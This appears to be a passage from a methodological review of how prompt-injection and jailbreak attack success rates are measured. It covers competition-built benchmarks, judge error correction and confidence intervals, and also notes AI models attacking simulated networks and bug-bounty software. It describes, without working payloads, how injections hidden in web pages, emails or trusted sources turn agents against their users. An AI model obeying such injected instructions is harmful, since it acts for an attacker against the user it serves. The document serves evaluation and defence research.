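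A model's security ranking can change with the environment. The system card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests of Anthropic's models without their additional safeguards. In coding environments, attacks succeeded in 0.56 per cent of attempts against Opus 5 and 0.45 per cent against Claude Mythos 5. In web browsing, the rates were 3.7 and 29.7 per cent. A buyer who saw only the coding results would consider the two models about equally secure. The tests used different attackers, so the environment may not fully explain the different results.

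*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) concludes that a defence's results on one benchmark do not show that it works against the wider range of injection attacks. It compares benchmarks by user task, attack instruction and point of entry. Among them, WASP includes instructions hidden from the user in a web page's code, and DualView covers malicious text that has spread into a source the agent trusts.

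### Attacks from public competitions

Templates written by researchers reflect what a few people thought of, whereas a competition pays many people to keep trying attacks and records everything they do. One competition, LLMail-Inject, targeted an email assistant and produced 208,095 different attacks in four scenarios, according to *The Devil is in the Context*.

Gray Swan has run the competitions that AI developers cite most in the system cards and reports discussed here. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025 with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded total successes, speed and being first to break a model. An automated judge ruled on each entry,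 and entrants could appeal to human experts.

The organisers built the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from these successes. They filtered the attacks with a stricter automated judge and sampled up to five for each combination of model and scenario, which left 4,700. Every attack in ART had therefore worked at least once, although only about 3 per cent of attempts in the competition had succeeded. Unlike AgentDojo, ART includes attacks typed by the user as well as injections hidden in outside content, so its overall score mixes two threat models. In the competition, the success rate was 5.7 per cent for attacks typed by the user and 27.1 per cent for hidden injections.

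Dziemian and colleagues describe a later Gray Swan competition that covered only indirect prompt injection. It had 464 participants, $40,000 in prizes and 13 models. The organisers hid the models' names and effectively randomised which one each participant saw first, so that participants would not put all their effort into famous models. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked and submit it for judging when they thought it had worked.

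That procedure allows success to be measured per attempt or per submission. After deduplication, there were 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2 per cent. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8 per cent.

To remove duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues compared digital fingerprints of the attacks on each model in each scenario and deleted exact copies. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, so lightly edited copies stayed in. The researchers later found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one participant, that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. These count as 63 successes, though they are closer to one idea. If that idea stops working on a new model, all 63 may fail together.

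Unlike the stranger in the email example, the participants could see the conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The bound isn't strict, because the rates average over beginners and experts, and a real expert with less information might still exceed the average. The incentives also differ, since a criminal who failed 500 times might lose his account, while a participant would lose nothing.

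### How old attacks score new models

A benchmark built from attacks that have already succeeded is biased, and the direction of the bias depends on the model being tested. Gray Swan's work has produced at least three published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5. In the indirect injection competition, 0.5 per cent of attempts against it succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues then chose 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each model and scenario, and replayed them on every model; 2.5 per cent worked on Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on another Gray Swan benchmark, made of very strong attacks, a single attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. All three rates can be correct because they are averages over different collections of attacks.

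The mix of source models matters most. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks came from successes against Opus 4.5, because so few attacks had broken it. They worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A set drawn mainly from weak models will therefore make a strong new model look nearly immune.

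In a hypothetical example, a benchmark has 900 attacks that broke weak older models and 100 that broke strong ones. If 1 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second succeed against a new model, its ASR is (9 + 40) / 1,000, or 4.9 per cent. With 100 attacks in the first group and 900 in the second, the same success rates would give an ASR of 36.1 per cent.

Builders can correct for this by choosing attacks that work on many models. Such attacks are less likely to depend on one model's quirks, but they are far stronger than the average attempt, so the resulting ASR does not show how often ordinary attackers succeed. The benchmark in the Opus 5 system card appears to use such attacks. The Japanese site TechFeed describes it as 1,130 broadly effective attacks in 28 scenarios. It cannot be the set of 2,679, because Anthropic says the competition behind the Opus 5 benchmark included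 Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is not among the 13 models Dziemian and colleagues list.

On this newer benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the success rates rose to 2.0 and 20.0 per cent. How much the rate rises with repeated attempts depends on how success varies between goals. According to TechFeed, the benchmark replaced ART because Claude models had almost stopped failing on it.

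Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't comparable with the others, because participants developed attacks against that model, whereas newer models face only attacks written for other models. The same problem affects comparisons between generations. On the 2,679 attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ASR of 45 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro, released too late for the competition, had 16 per cent. Some of that improvement is probably real, but the older model also faced attacks written specifically to break it.

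Attacks developed against one model can be much less effective against another. *CounterSteer* (2026) replays attacks from an earlier competition on a model that the participants had not attacked. Only 7 per cent worked, rising to 25 per cent after the researchers removed the scenario's warnings against following injected instructions. A low success rate for old attacks may therefore reflect the age of the attacks as much as the robustness of the model.

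New models may also have learned from the attacks, because Gray Swan gives each developer the data on its own models to help make later models more robust. A model trained on some of the attacks may resist them without resisting new ones. *CounterSteer* found a related effect in defences, where one configuration did best on the attacks used to tune it but failed a later check. Keeping the benchmark private and renewing it regularly, as Gray Swan plans to do, reduces the problem.

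Gray Swan's Shade is an automated attacker that adapts to the model it targets and improves with practice. Anthropic gave it 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 40 coding scenarios, and it succeeded at least once in 13 of them. Shade had already practised on the same scenarios with earlier models. The Beam report, which also used Shade, cautions that it was trained against Claude models, so it may have been less effective against other developers' models. These scores may not predict how well real attacks would work.

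### Lists of harmful prompts

Before agents became common, most benchmarks were lists of requests that a chatbot should refuse. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) collected 510 harmful behaviours in *HarmBench* so that researchers could compare jailbreaks on the same goals. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) followed with *StrongREJECT*, which has 313 prompts and a scoring method that gives little credit to vague or useless answers. Neither benchmark includes tools that a model could misuse or a user whom an attacker could target, so both are now mainly of historical interest for testing agents.

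They left open whether the prompts are harmful. The 160 prompts by Chu and colleagues cover 16 types of policy violation, with ten prompts for each. For some types, including adult content, models answered 80 to 94 per cent of the prompts without any jailbreak. Chu and colleagues also reported success rates above 80 per cent on political prompts for two OpenAI models, and concluded that OpenAI was failing to enforce its own ban.

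Chouldechova and colleagues consider that conclusion misleading because they judged only one of the ten political prompts to be a clear violation and seven to be borderline. A model that refused the one clear violation and answered the other nine would have an ASR of 90 per cent. The correct ASR depends heavily on how the seven borderline prompts are classified, so a benchmark's builders should classify them and give their reasons before they run any model.

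Success is easier to judge for indirect prompt injection. If an email assistant sends a friendly greeting because a stranger told it to in a message, the attack has succeeded even though the greeting is harmless, because the assistant acted for the wrong person. But an average that counts a greeting and a stolen login code equally doesn't show how much the successes matter.

### When the AI system is the attacker

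In a capability benchmark, the AI system under test attacks a piece of software or a network instead of being the target itself, so a high score is bad for defenders. Builders still need an environment, a goal and a success check, but there is usually no user for the system to serve.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built *Cybench* from 40 tasks that had appeared in four hacking competitions. In each task, the attacker has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden string of text (the flag), so success is easy to check. The fastest human teams' solving times, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours, give a measure of each task's difficulty. The tasks are professional-level, but each was designed to be solvable, and the solver knows that a flaw exists. Cybench no longer separates the strongest models. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the tasks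 the company tested it on when allowed 30 attempts at each.

*BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), tests agents on flaws in 25 real software systems instead of puzzles. It uses 40 bug bounties, which are rewards, here from $10 to $30,485, that organisations paid to people who reported the flaws. An agent can try to find an unknown flaw, exploit one it has been told about, or repair it. The best agents in the paper, which are old by now, repaired 90 per cent of the flaws but found only 12.5 per cent without help. This gap shows how much a score depends on what the benchmark's builders reveal in advance. The dollar values make the results easier to interpret than a count of puzzles. But they measure what an owner paid for a report, and a criminal's use of the same flaw could cause a far larger loss or none at all, which matters to anyone who uses the scores in a risk model.

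Both benchmarks test individual steps, but a real intrusion links many of them. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network, which security professionals call a range, where an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploration to full control. Models get credit for partial progress, so one that stops at step 20 scores higher than one that stops at step 5. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so.

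The range has no active defenders, and an agent is not penalised for setting off alarms. In a company with a competent security team, a single alarm might end the attack, and the team could change passwords or disconnect machines while the agent was still working. The success rate of three in ten therefore applies to a network that nobody is watching. Some small organisations have networks much like that, and for them the lack of defenders in the range matters less.

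## Who decides that an attack succeeded, and what do their mistakes do to the result?

A judge, the person or program that marks each attack as a success or a failure, can miss a successful attack or count a failed one as a success. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successes. Judges with the same overall accuracy can have very different TPRs and FPRs.

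### The mistakes each kind of judge makes

Researchers usually check other judges against human raters, but people are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree. Three people rated each of the 400 chatbot replies in the dataset JailbreakQR as failed, partially successful or successful. Their agreement was 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance (Mu, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, 2026). Raters may also lack the expertise to assess an answer (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, *The Jailbreak Tax*, 2025). Most people can tell that a model has answered a question about bombs, but not whether the answer is any good.

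Keyword matching is the cheapest method. A program looks for a stock refusal phrase at the start of the reply and counts every reply without one as a success. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warned parents about the danger, but the program recorded a successful jailbreak because the warning didn't use a listed phrase. On replies that people had labelled, keyword matching counted every incoherent reply as a success and missed about 12 per cent of the substantive harmful answers.

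Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples to judge whether an attack succeeded. HarmBench's classifier checks whether a reply is an instance of a specified harmful behaviour. Some researchers have used content-moderation classifiers instead, but detecting harmful content is a different task. Mu notes that a reply can be toxic without answering the request, and that a harmful answer can be politely worded. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the moderation classifier Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT judge had a much lower false positive rate but agreed with the human raters less often overall.

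A GPT judge is a general-purpose language model that reads the request and the reply and decides whether the attack succeeded. Such judges can mistake a reply on the right topic for an answer. Davis and colleagues describe a model that, when asked how to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices, gave advice on investigating a compromised wallet. The judge counted this as a success. More structured methods give the judge narrower questions. In StrongREJECT, the judge assesses whether the model refused and, if not, how specific and convincing the reply is. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each.

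For agents, a program can check whether an attack succeeded by inspecting the final state of the environment, as AgentDojo's does. This leaves few opportunities for false positives, because the program checks whether the harmful action, such as a money transfer, took place. But the check can be too strict. *AgentArmor* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who wants all of a user's unread email. AgentDojo's check records a failed attack if the agent leaves out one message or misspells the attacker's address, even though the agent has obeyed the attacker. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore also reports a relaxed measure on AgentDojo, which counts attempts at the harmful action even when details are wrong or missing. The strict measure suits an estimate of this year's losses, while the relaxed one is better for seeing whether the agent can be turned against its user.

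*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four of the five benchmarks it reviewed rely mainly on yes-or-no checks of this kind. It recommends examining the agent's whole sequence of actions, which would reveal attacks that nearly worked. But a person or language model would usually have to read the sequence, which would bring back the mistakes that state checks avoid.

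### How the mistakes bias the success rate

Suppose a share α of attacks really succeed. The judge marks a fraction TPR of these as successes, which contributes TPR × α to the attack success rate (ASR). The remaining 1 − α fail, and the judge marks a fraction FPR of them as successes too. The expected ASR is the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

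Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula for tests with one attempt per goal. In their example, systems A and B both have an α of 0.5, and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on each. Yet the expected ASR is 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on A, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on B:

$$0.76 \times 0.5 + 0.16 \times 0.5 = 0.46 \qquad 0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.60$$

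A buyer would see a gap of 14 percentage points between two equally vulnerable systems, and testing more goals would only make the buyer more confident that the systems differ.

Real judges do make more mistakes on some systems than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful ones, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Language-model judges can also favour their own output. Mistakes depend on the type of attack too, because attacks that use strings of nonsense characters can cause garbled replies that some judges count as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each system and attack method.

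False positives matter most when successes are rare. The following figures are for an invented judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.02:

| True α | Expected ASR | Share of flagged successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% | 98% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 83% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 4% |

When α is 1 per cent, the judge correctly flags 0.9 per cent of all attacks and wrongly flags 1.98 per cent, so more than two-thirds of the reported successes are mistakes. If the developer then made successful attacks ten times rarer, the ASR would fall only from 2.9 to 2.1 per cent.

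### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for α gives a corrected estimate:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

The correction gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 for system B. Both equal 0.5, as they should. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form. The correction requires a judge that is better than random guessing, meaning its TPR is above its FPR.

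*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the numbers needed to apply it. Its judge combines three automated evaluators, and on 600 human-labelled examples it had an FPR of 2.3 per cent and missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks. With those error rates, a true α of 50 per cent would produce an ASR of about 39 per cent, and a true α of 2 per cent would produce one of about 3.8 per cent. The judge makes systems with an α above about 9 per cent look safer than they are, and systems with a lower α look more dangerous. It missed 33 per cent of real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4 per cent in cyber, so one correction for all subjects would be wrong for both.

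The choice of examples also affects the measured error rates. For two of the models, the researchers drew 400 examples, half of which the judge had flagged, which provides enough successes to study. But if the judge flagged fewer than half of the replies in the full test, a direct count from this sample will overstate the FPR and understate the share of jailbreaks that the judge misses. Weighting the examples to match the full test corrects this.

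The corrected figure is also only as certain as the TPR and FPR. The judge marked 14 of the 200 goals tested on the email assistant, or 7 per cent, as achieved. If people had checked this judge on 100 real successes and 100 real failures, and it had flagged 90 of the successes and two of the failures (invented figures), the corrected estimate would be (0.07 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 5.7 per cent. But two mistakes in 100 are compatible with an FPR anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. The corrected estimate would be about 7.5 per cent with the lowest FPR in that range and zero with the highest, even before allowing for chance in the 200 goals.

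*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, shows how to combine these uncertainties. Its judge correctly matched 61 of 70 similar pairs of comments and wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar pairs. A program drew new values for the judged rate, the TPR and the FPR 10,000 times, varying them as much as chance would, and applied the correction to each set. The middle 95 per cent of the results formed the interval.

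When successes are rare, testers should put most of their labelling effort into estimating the judge's false positive rate. If the true attack success rate is 1 per cent, an error of one percentage point in the false positive rate shifts the expected measured success rate by 0.99 points, whereas the same error in the true positive rate shifts it by 0.01. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the human-labelled examples between successes and failures to make the confidence interval as short as possible.

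*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a judge is so poor that its TPR and FPR are close together. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, for example, every percentage point of error in the measured ASR becomes ten points in the corrected estimate. An ASR of zero is also hard to interpret. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge assessing agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns and gave one batch a failure rate of 0 per cent. Without human labels, nobody could tell whether the agents had done well or the judge had missed every failure.

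Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the TPR and FPR. People label a small random sample of the replies, and the judge labels all of them. In the version that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes, the estimate is

$$\hat{\alpha} = \bar{Y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{sample}})$$

where Ȳ is the success rate according to people, p̂ is the rate according to the judge, and λ controls how much the judge's labels count. Suppose, with invented figures, that the judge flags 9 per cent of 10,000 replies. People label 500 of them and find that 6 per cent are successes, while the judge flags 10 per cent of the same 500. The sample apparently contained slightly more successes than the full set. With λ at 1, the estimate is therefore 6 + (9 − 10), or 5 per cent.

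The judge flagged far too many replies in this example, but that didn't bias the estimate, because the same mistakes appear in both of the judge's rates and roughly cancel out. The method sets λ to reduce random variation, so a useless judge gets a λ near zero and barely changes the human estimate. However, testers need new human labels for every model. They can reuse a TPR and FPR from an earlier model only if the judge makes the same mistakes on the new one, and the evidence from Claude 2.1 suggests that it may not.

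### False positives over many attempts

If an attacker can try again, a goal usually counts as achieved when the judge flags any attempt as a success. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in *N* failed attempts is 1 − (1 − FPR)^*N*, where FPR is the judge's false positive rate. With an FPR of 1 per cent, a goal that can never be achieved has a 9.6 per cent chance of being marked as achieved within ten attempts and 63 per cent within 100. If the judge's mistakes are concentrated on a few goals, it will wrongly mark fewer goals as achieved, but it will mark those few almost every time.

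*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that false positives inflated the attack success rate (ASR) of Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a prompt. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of the attacks tested. After the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful, it had the lowest. This adjustment removes false positives but doesn't add the successes that the judge missed, so it can make an attack look weaker than it is. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If successes are rare, people can often check every flagged reply, which takes much less work than checking every attempt.

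Some attacks also use a judge's scores to choose each new attempt, so they may end up exploiting the judge's mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tracked several attacks as they progressed and found no clear rise in how harmful people considered the replies.

### Tests of language-model judges

Mu compared six judges on two human-labelled datasets, using the same language model for the five that needed one. JADES did best on both. On JailbreakQR it had an accuracy of 92.3 per cent and a false positive rate of 5.8 per cent, followed by StrongREJECT at 89.5 per cent accuracy and the HarmBench classifier at 88.3 per cent. The team that created JADES also created JailbreakQR, so the two may share assumptions about what counts as success, but the other dataset, JailMeter-Eva, came from the team behind a rival judge.

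Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a judge when most attacks fail. In JailMeter-Eva, only 73 of the 330 replies are successful jailbreaks, so a judge that always answered "failed" would be 78 per cent accurate. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, reached 85.5 per cent, but more than a third of the successes it flagged were false. Even JADES had a false positive rate of 3.9 per cent, about 20 times the 0.2 per cent success rate per attempt that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5 on indirect prompt injections. JailMeter-Eva leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the false positive rate in an ordinary test should be lower, but it would have to be far lower for the judge to measure a success rate of 0.2 per cent without human help.

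*A Coin Flip for Safety* reached the much gloomier conclusion that the four judges it tested did little better than chance. The study collected more than 6,000 human labels on replies from four models and tested the judges on a balanced subset, in which half the replies were harmful. When the attacker simply asked for something harmful, the HarmBench classifier was 45 per cent accurate on replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58 per cent accurate on replies from a larger Gemma model.

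Much of the difference from Mu's results comes from which replies people labelled. They saw only replies that a StrongREJECT classifier had flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. The low accuracy therefore applies to flagged replies rather than to a whole test, and it makes a second judge a poor way to check what the first has flagged. Averaging several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

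Davis and colleagues gave three small models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the same short instruction to judge whether a reply complied with the request. For one automated jailbreak, the attack success rate was 6 per cent with Qwen as the judge and 88 per cent with Gemma. On a separate set of human-labelled replies, Qwen missed 74 per cent of the substantive harmful answers, while Gemma missed 30 per cent but counted 38 per cent of generic refusals as successes. Part of the 82-point gap may come from the attack itself, which was rerun with each judge and could produce different prompts. Larger models may be better judges.

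Their alternative is to show a model only the reply and have it guess the request. The reply counts as a success if the guess matches the real request more often than a set of similar decoys does. This reduced the gap for the same attack from 82 points to 12 and almost eliminated false positives on refusals. But it missed many real successes, often because the reply revealed too little about the request.

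A judge also needs to apply the policy it has been given. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this by giving judges a written safety policy and a record of an agent's actions, and asking whether the agent had behaved safely. They reworded the policy without changing its meaning, and three people had to agree that each rewrite was equivalent. They also ran the judges three times with the original policy to find out how often verdicts changed by chance.

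Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning altered the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash 3.5 to 7.6 percentage points more often than expected by chance. The excess for GPT-5.4-mini was 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed none. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front was especially disruptive, changing 9.1 per cent of DeepSeek's verdicts.

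When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32 to 71 per cent of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. This change had at least three times the effect of any equivalent rewrite, so their results don't support their conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. The judges followed the policy, but imperfectly. An excess of several percentage points is still enough to reverse the order of two systems with similar ASRs, so testers should use identical wording for every system they compare.

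### Successes that yield nothing useful

A judge can be right that a model complied even when the answer is useless. The human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* marked replies as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the malicious code it wrote would not run. This criterion is a reasonable test of whether the model's training kept it from trying to comply, but a poor measure of what an attacker gained.

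Nikolić and colleagues measured the difference using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, applied eight types of jailbreak, and checked whether the answers were correct. The loss, which they call the jailbreak tax, is

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

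Accuracy under a jailbreak is measured only on the questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. On mathematics questions, every jailbreak got past the refusals, but one reduced accuracy by as much as 92 per cent, which would take a model from 90 per cent correct to about 7 per cent. Another method, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, had little effect on accuracy. Two jailbreaks with nearly identical attack success rates can therefore differ greatly in how much they help an attacker.

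The tax has since fallen for stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models with five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 per cent when allowed to reason at length. The strongest jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2 per cent. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse. But multiple-choice questions may understate the loss on longer work. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40 per cent.

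## How certain is a measured success rate?

Even with a perfect judge, a second test of the email assistant on 200 goals would probably not produce exactly 14 successes, because the testers would draw different goals and the assistant would sometimes respond differently to the same email. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the measured rate. If testers repeated the whole test many times and calculated a 95 per cent interval each time, about 95 per cent of those intervals should contain the true attack success probability.

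Several methods are meant to quantify the uncertainty in a measured proportion. Their results differ most when trials are few and successes are rare, which is common in security testing.

### Four intervals for one result

The normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. With *k* successes in *n* trials and a measured rate p̂ = *k*/*n*, the 95 per cent interval is

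$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one.

Wilson's interval uses the same bell curve but asks of each possible true rate whether the observed result would be surprising if that rate were correct. It keeps the rates for which the answer is no:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

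The 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of the bell curve. It excludes a rate only if, at that rate, the chance of a count at least as high as the observed one, or the chance of a count at least as low, is below 2.5 per cent.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each success rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally plausible, then after *k* successes in *n* attempts the true rate has a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution. The interval is the middle 95 per cent of this distribution. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95 per cent probability of being inside the interval.

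The table applies all four to the 200 goals and to an invented pilot test in which one goal out of 20 succeeded.

| Method | 1 success in 20 (5%) | 14 successes in 200 (7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −4.6% to 14.6% | 3.5% to 10.5% |
| Wilson | 0.9% to 23.6% | 4.2% to 11.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.1% to 24.9% | 3.9% to 11.5% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.2% to 23.8% | 4.2% to 11.4% |

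The choice of method for calculating the confidence interval hardly matters with 200 goals, but with 20, the normal approximation gives an interval that includes impossible negative rates. Its upper limit, which is the one that matters to a defender, is also about nine percentage points lower than those of the other methods.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended using the normal approximation to calculate error bars for language model benchmarks, at a time when most results had none. His advice assumes a large number of questions, though one of the benchmarks in his worked example has only 164. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, agree that benchmarks need error bars but argue against this method below a few hundred data points. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained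 the true rate. At 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95 per cent intervals contained it only 92.5 per cent of the time, and smaller tests were worse. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals and deliberately sets no cut-off above which the normal approximation becomes safe.

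The figure of 92.5 per cent understates the problem for attacks. It is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and the approximation is worst near the ends of that range. If the true rate is 1 per cent, 37 per cent of tests with 100 trials will have no successes. In those tests, the normal interval is a single point at zero and misses the true rate, so its coverage cannot exceed 63 per cent. Wilson's interval has a coverage of about 92 per cent for the same true rate and number of trials.

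### After zero successes

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing Anthropic's system card, that attacks on browser agents had a success rate of zero across 129 test scenarios. That figure presumably applies to the model with additional safeguards, since some web-browsing attacks had worked without them.

To see what a clean result rules out, suppose the true rate is *p*. The chance of no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

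$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 129 scenarios the bound is about 2.3 per cent, so the result is compatible with as many as 2,300 successes in every 100,000 attacks of the kind tested. The bound applies to scenarios, however many attempts the attacker made in each one.

Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that showing a rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a success. The same formula gives about 3,000 trials for 0.1 per cent and 30,000 for 0.01 per cent. If there is a single success, showing a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 4,700 trials. Claiming a lower rate than the number of trials supports requires assumptions about how failures behave outside the observed range.

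Kaur also measures how much a clean result, meaning one with no failures, should change the odds between two possible harm rates. On a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of the jailbreak collection AdvBench, a clean result cuts the odds of a 1 per cent harm rate against a 0.5 per cent rate by a factor of about 14. It cuts the odds of a 0.1 per cent rate against a 0.05 per cent rate by a factor of only 1.3, because either rate would be expected to produce few or no failures.

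An attack that better distinguishes unsafe systems from safe ones can provide more evidence than a longer list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of safe ones. One unsuccessful campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if unsafe systems fail on 0.1 per cent of prompts and safe ones on 0.05 per cent. But an unsuccessful campaign provides no evidence of safety if it would succeed equally often against safe and unsafe systems. Kaur's sample sizes also assume that trials are approximately independent, and benchmark trials often aren't.

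### Attacks that succeed or fail together

Attacks in one scenario share the user's task, the agent's tools and often the attacker's goal. If the email assistant never opens attachments, every attack hidden in an attachment will fail, and the fiftieth failure will add almost nothing to the first. Statisticians call such groups clusters. They describe the similarity within a cluster by a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one result gives no information about the next and 1 if all attacks in a scenario succeed or fail together. With *m* attacks in each scenario, the variance of the measured rate grows by the design effect:

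$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho \qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Gray Swan's newer benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, or about 40 per scenario. If ρ were 0.1, a value invented for illustration, the design effect would be 4.9 and the attacks would carry about as much information as 229 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on this benchmark was 3.1 per cent for a single attempt. If the attacks were independent and each counted once, the Wilson interval would run from 2.2 to 4.3 per cent. With 229 effective attacks, it would run from 1.5 to 6.2 per cent.

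Writing more attacks for the same scenarios soon adds little precision. With 28 scenarios and a ρ of 0.1, the effective number can never exceed 28/0.1, or 280. Spreading the 1,130 attacks over 226 scenarios, five in each, would raise it to about 807.

Real correlations can be much higher than 0.1. Miller corrected the standard errors on three question-answering benchmarks for clusters. The correction made the error 1.1 times as large on one, 1.9 times as large on another and more than three times as large on DROP, where 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages. These ratios imply a ρ of very roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, if the clusters are similar in size. At 0.5, Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks would give about as much information as 55 independent ones. Results on attack benchmarks may be more or less correlated than results on reading tests, so benchmark builders should estimate ρ from their own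 results and publish it.

Repeated attempts at one goal form a cluster too. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude's browser agent with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment, and reported success rates from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each combination of model and safeguards. If the attacker used all 100 attempts each time, each rate covers only 22 to 32 environments. With that few environments, the rates reported with improved safeguards, 1.4 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 1.9 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, are too close to rank the two models.

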